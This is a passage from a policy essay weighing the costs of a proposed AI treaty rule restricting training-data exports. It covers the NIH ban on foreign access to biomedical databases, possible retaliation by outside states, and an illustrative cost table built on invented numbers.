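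China had begun building replacements long before the ban. The same article reports that China has 20 national scientific data centres, including a population health archive. Duplicate archives are expensive, but they reduce the harm another country can do by closing its own.

Like the treaty clause, the ban treats everyone in a country alike, whatever they intend to do with the data, but it covers different data. NIH's databases hold records that doctors and scientists collected for medicine. A treaty limited to made-to-order data would mostly leave these databases open, while one with a low size threshold would close them.

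The restrictions have also started to affect scientists at home. The April ban excluded foreigners from existing databases. In December, NIH (2025) built on it by proposing a broader policy on controlled access, which would change how Americans share new data with each other. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human-data access policy* reports that federally funded researchers would have to share several kinds of human genetic data and brain images only through controlled databases. Neuroscientists objected because their field has long relied on sharing scans openly.

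### Retaliation

Retaliation would matter more to members whose developers have run short of public data. *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI* (2025), a proposal from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, assumes that leading developers have already used most of the public web. It proposes that American trade negotiators obtain other countries' private data on subjects such as factory operations and drug development, if possible under deals that shut out rivals. A country outside the treaty could make similar deals and leave members without the data.

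The NIH ban drew warnings of this. In *Data Blockades Obstruct Global Scientific Progress*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, Li (2025) called the ban a turn towards "data protectionism". The Chinese genomics company BGI pointed out that Chinese scientists had contributed data to databases they could no longer access. In CiberCuba's *The U.S. prohibits access to biomedical databases for the Cuban regime*, Gladys Maestre, a Venezuelan neuroscientist who works in Texas, warned that other governments might respond with similar measures against American scientists.

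China already restricts some of the data that foreign scientists would want. The China Kadoorie Biobank follows the health of about half a million Chinese adults, and *Natural selection exerted by historical coronavirus epidemic(s)* used its genetic records. According to the paper's data statement, Chinese regulations limit the sharing of those records, although foreign scientists can still analyse them by working with the biobank's researchers. The regulations are older than the NIH ban, so they are not retaliation for it, but China could retaliate by refusing these collaborations, without passing a new law.

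Countries outside the treaty could retaliate by withholding goods instead of data. China's rare earth controls of October 2025 show how quickly a dispute over technology can spread to magnets and car parts. A small state has much less to withhold, and its complaints do the members almost no harm.

### An illustration with two rules

In an example with invented numbers, companies in the treaty's member states sell $10 billion of data a year to outside states, in 10,000 sales. A *narrow rule* that blocks only made-to-order training data would stop 500 of those sales, worth $1 billion. A *broad rule* that blocks any dataset above a certain size would stop 4,000 sales, worth $6 billion, including weather records, aircraft engine readings and hospital archives.

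A seller loses only 20% of the price of each blocked sale, because it doesn't have to pay for doing the work. It will also have spent $20,000 on the licence application that officials refused.

The outside states then apply the same rule to their own exports. Members use $50 billion of data a year, and the share they buy from outside states matches those states' share of the world's data. If outside states hold 20% of the world's data, members buy $10 billion from them, and if they hold 60%, $30 billion. The narrow rule blocks 10% of those purchases and the broad rule blocks 60%. Replacing a blocked dataset costs 1.5 times its original price.

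| Rule and share of data held outside | Lost profit on exports | Licence applications | Extra cost of replacing imports | Total cost to members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 20% outside | $200m | $10m | $500m | $710m |
| Narrow, 60% outside | $200m | $10m | $1,500m | $1,710m |
| Broad, 20% outside | $1,200m | $80m | $3,000m | $4,280m |
| Broad, 60% outside | $1,200m | $80m | $9,000m | $10,280m |

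The broad rule costs members about six times as much as the narrow one and still misses small files of expert-written tasks. Retaliation is the largest cost in every row, so counting only lost sales and paperwork would leave out most of the total.

The calculation understates the cost of the broad rule because it assumes that members can replace any data if they pay enough. They can't replace a foreign hospital's records or another country's weather data.

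### Who would lose

American vendors would lose the most sales, and small vendors would suffer more than large ones. A large vendor could move its experts to other projects, but a startup with three customers, one of them in China, might lose a third of its revenue at once, and the lawyers and engineers who write its tasks would lose paid work.

Labs in member states might benefit at first, because they would have fewer rivals for the same experts. They could also pay more. Suppose a vendor spends $300,000 on a convincing copy of an office chat program and recovers the money by selling it to six labs for $50,000 each. If two of the labs are outside the treaty, the remaining four have to pay $75,000 each.

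The controls could cause trouble even for multinational companies that never sell data. A Canadian bank might commission 5,000 labelled examples of fraud for its own software and then find that its branch in São Paulo needed a licence to train on them. In the questionnaire that OECD/WTO used, about 70% of firms said it would be costly to separate their data by type or by country of origin. On average, firms expected a ban on transfers to raise their data management costs by 19.5%. They expected a ban combined with local storage to raise them by around 55%, and 8% said they might have to leave some markets. A narrow rule would spare most companies the work of separating their data, because a firm knows when it has ordered training data. Drafters could help the bank by exempting transfers within a company for its own use, although an AI developer with a foreign subsidiary would want the same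 exemption.

Scientists in treaty countries would lose colleagues and data from outside the treaty, and scientists elsewhere would be delayed in their work. Until they published, both groups would depend on officials to interpret the research exemption broadly.

Small outside states would be worst off because they could neither replace the data nor retaliate. CiberCuba quotes the Cuban neuroscientist Pedro Antonio Valdés Sosa, who called the NIH ban a "useless expression of resentment" and described some of the closed databases as crucial for understanding brain disorders. Cuba can't build 20 national data centres as China can, and its small population would limit what it gained from them.

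A country of 10 million people has about ten patients with a disease that affects one person in a million. It could not train a reliable diagnostic model on their scans alone, however much it spent. Treaty members with a combined population of 1.5 billion have about 1,500 such patients, which might be enough. If members withheld their scans, the small country's patients would depend on others being willing to sell them a finished model. The narrow rule would cause this problem only if the members' scans had been annotated to order, and its research exemption might cover those scans.

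The controls could also hold back AI development in languages with few speakers. Developers in member states have little commercial reason to make training tasks in a language with two million speakers, so the people most likely to make them live where the language is spoken. Like the scientists who took up Landsat images in the 1990s, these developers may have small budgets, and an extra barrier could be enough to stop them. These losses would add to developing countries' complaint that rich ones deny them technology. Aaronson warns that policies of this kind could reduce trust between nations. The next round of treaty negotiations would depend on that trust.

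### Whether the cost would bring states in

Supporters of the ban can reply that it is meant to disadvantage states that stay outside the treaty. If those states could buy everything members can without accepting the limits on AI development, governments would have less reason to join. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked partly on this principle.

That argument covers only outsiders' costs. In the illustration with the narrow rule and no retaliation, outside states lose $500 million replacing the data, again assuming a 50% extra cost, while members lose $210 million, so the pressure is on the outsiders. If outsiders retaliate and hold 60% of the world's data, they lose $1.1 billion, including the profit on the exports they block, but members lose $1.71 billion. Members might then be the first to ask for a compromise. A broader rule would not help, because it multiplies both sides' losses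 by about six.

An outside government would also compare what it loses under the controls with what it would give up by joining the treaty, and China would give up far more by joining. The incentive is most likely to work on a government that was already close to joining and whose developers cannot easily find another supplier.

It also works only if a government can end the burden by taking steps within its power. The NIH notice did not tell the six countries what steps would reopen the databases, so it burdens them without giving them an incentive to change. A treaty open to every country, with an equivalence finding for those that prefer to stay outside, would work better.

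An offer to let outside states join the treaty may come too late. In 1926 the International Research Council, through which the Allies had organised the boycott after the First World War, voted to admit the former enemy countries, but German academies declined to join. The boycott was more a punishment than a bargain, so a treaty with clear terms might not provoke the same resentment. But an outside state that had spent five years building its own data industry would need the members' data less, and its vendors would lobby against readmitting foreign competitors.

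Keeping data about modified viruses from spreading would be worth the small cost of a ban, even if no other government ever joined.

If a ban is meant to attract members, the drafters could delay its start until most of the world's suppliers were in member countries. The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until it had been ratified by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty's data clause could take effect only once members were home to vendors with, say, two-thirds of world sales of made-to-order training data. Officials would first need reliable sales figures, which is another reason to start with reporting by vendors. This threshold would probably delay the ban, but members would be less exposed to retaliation when it began.
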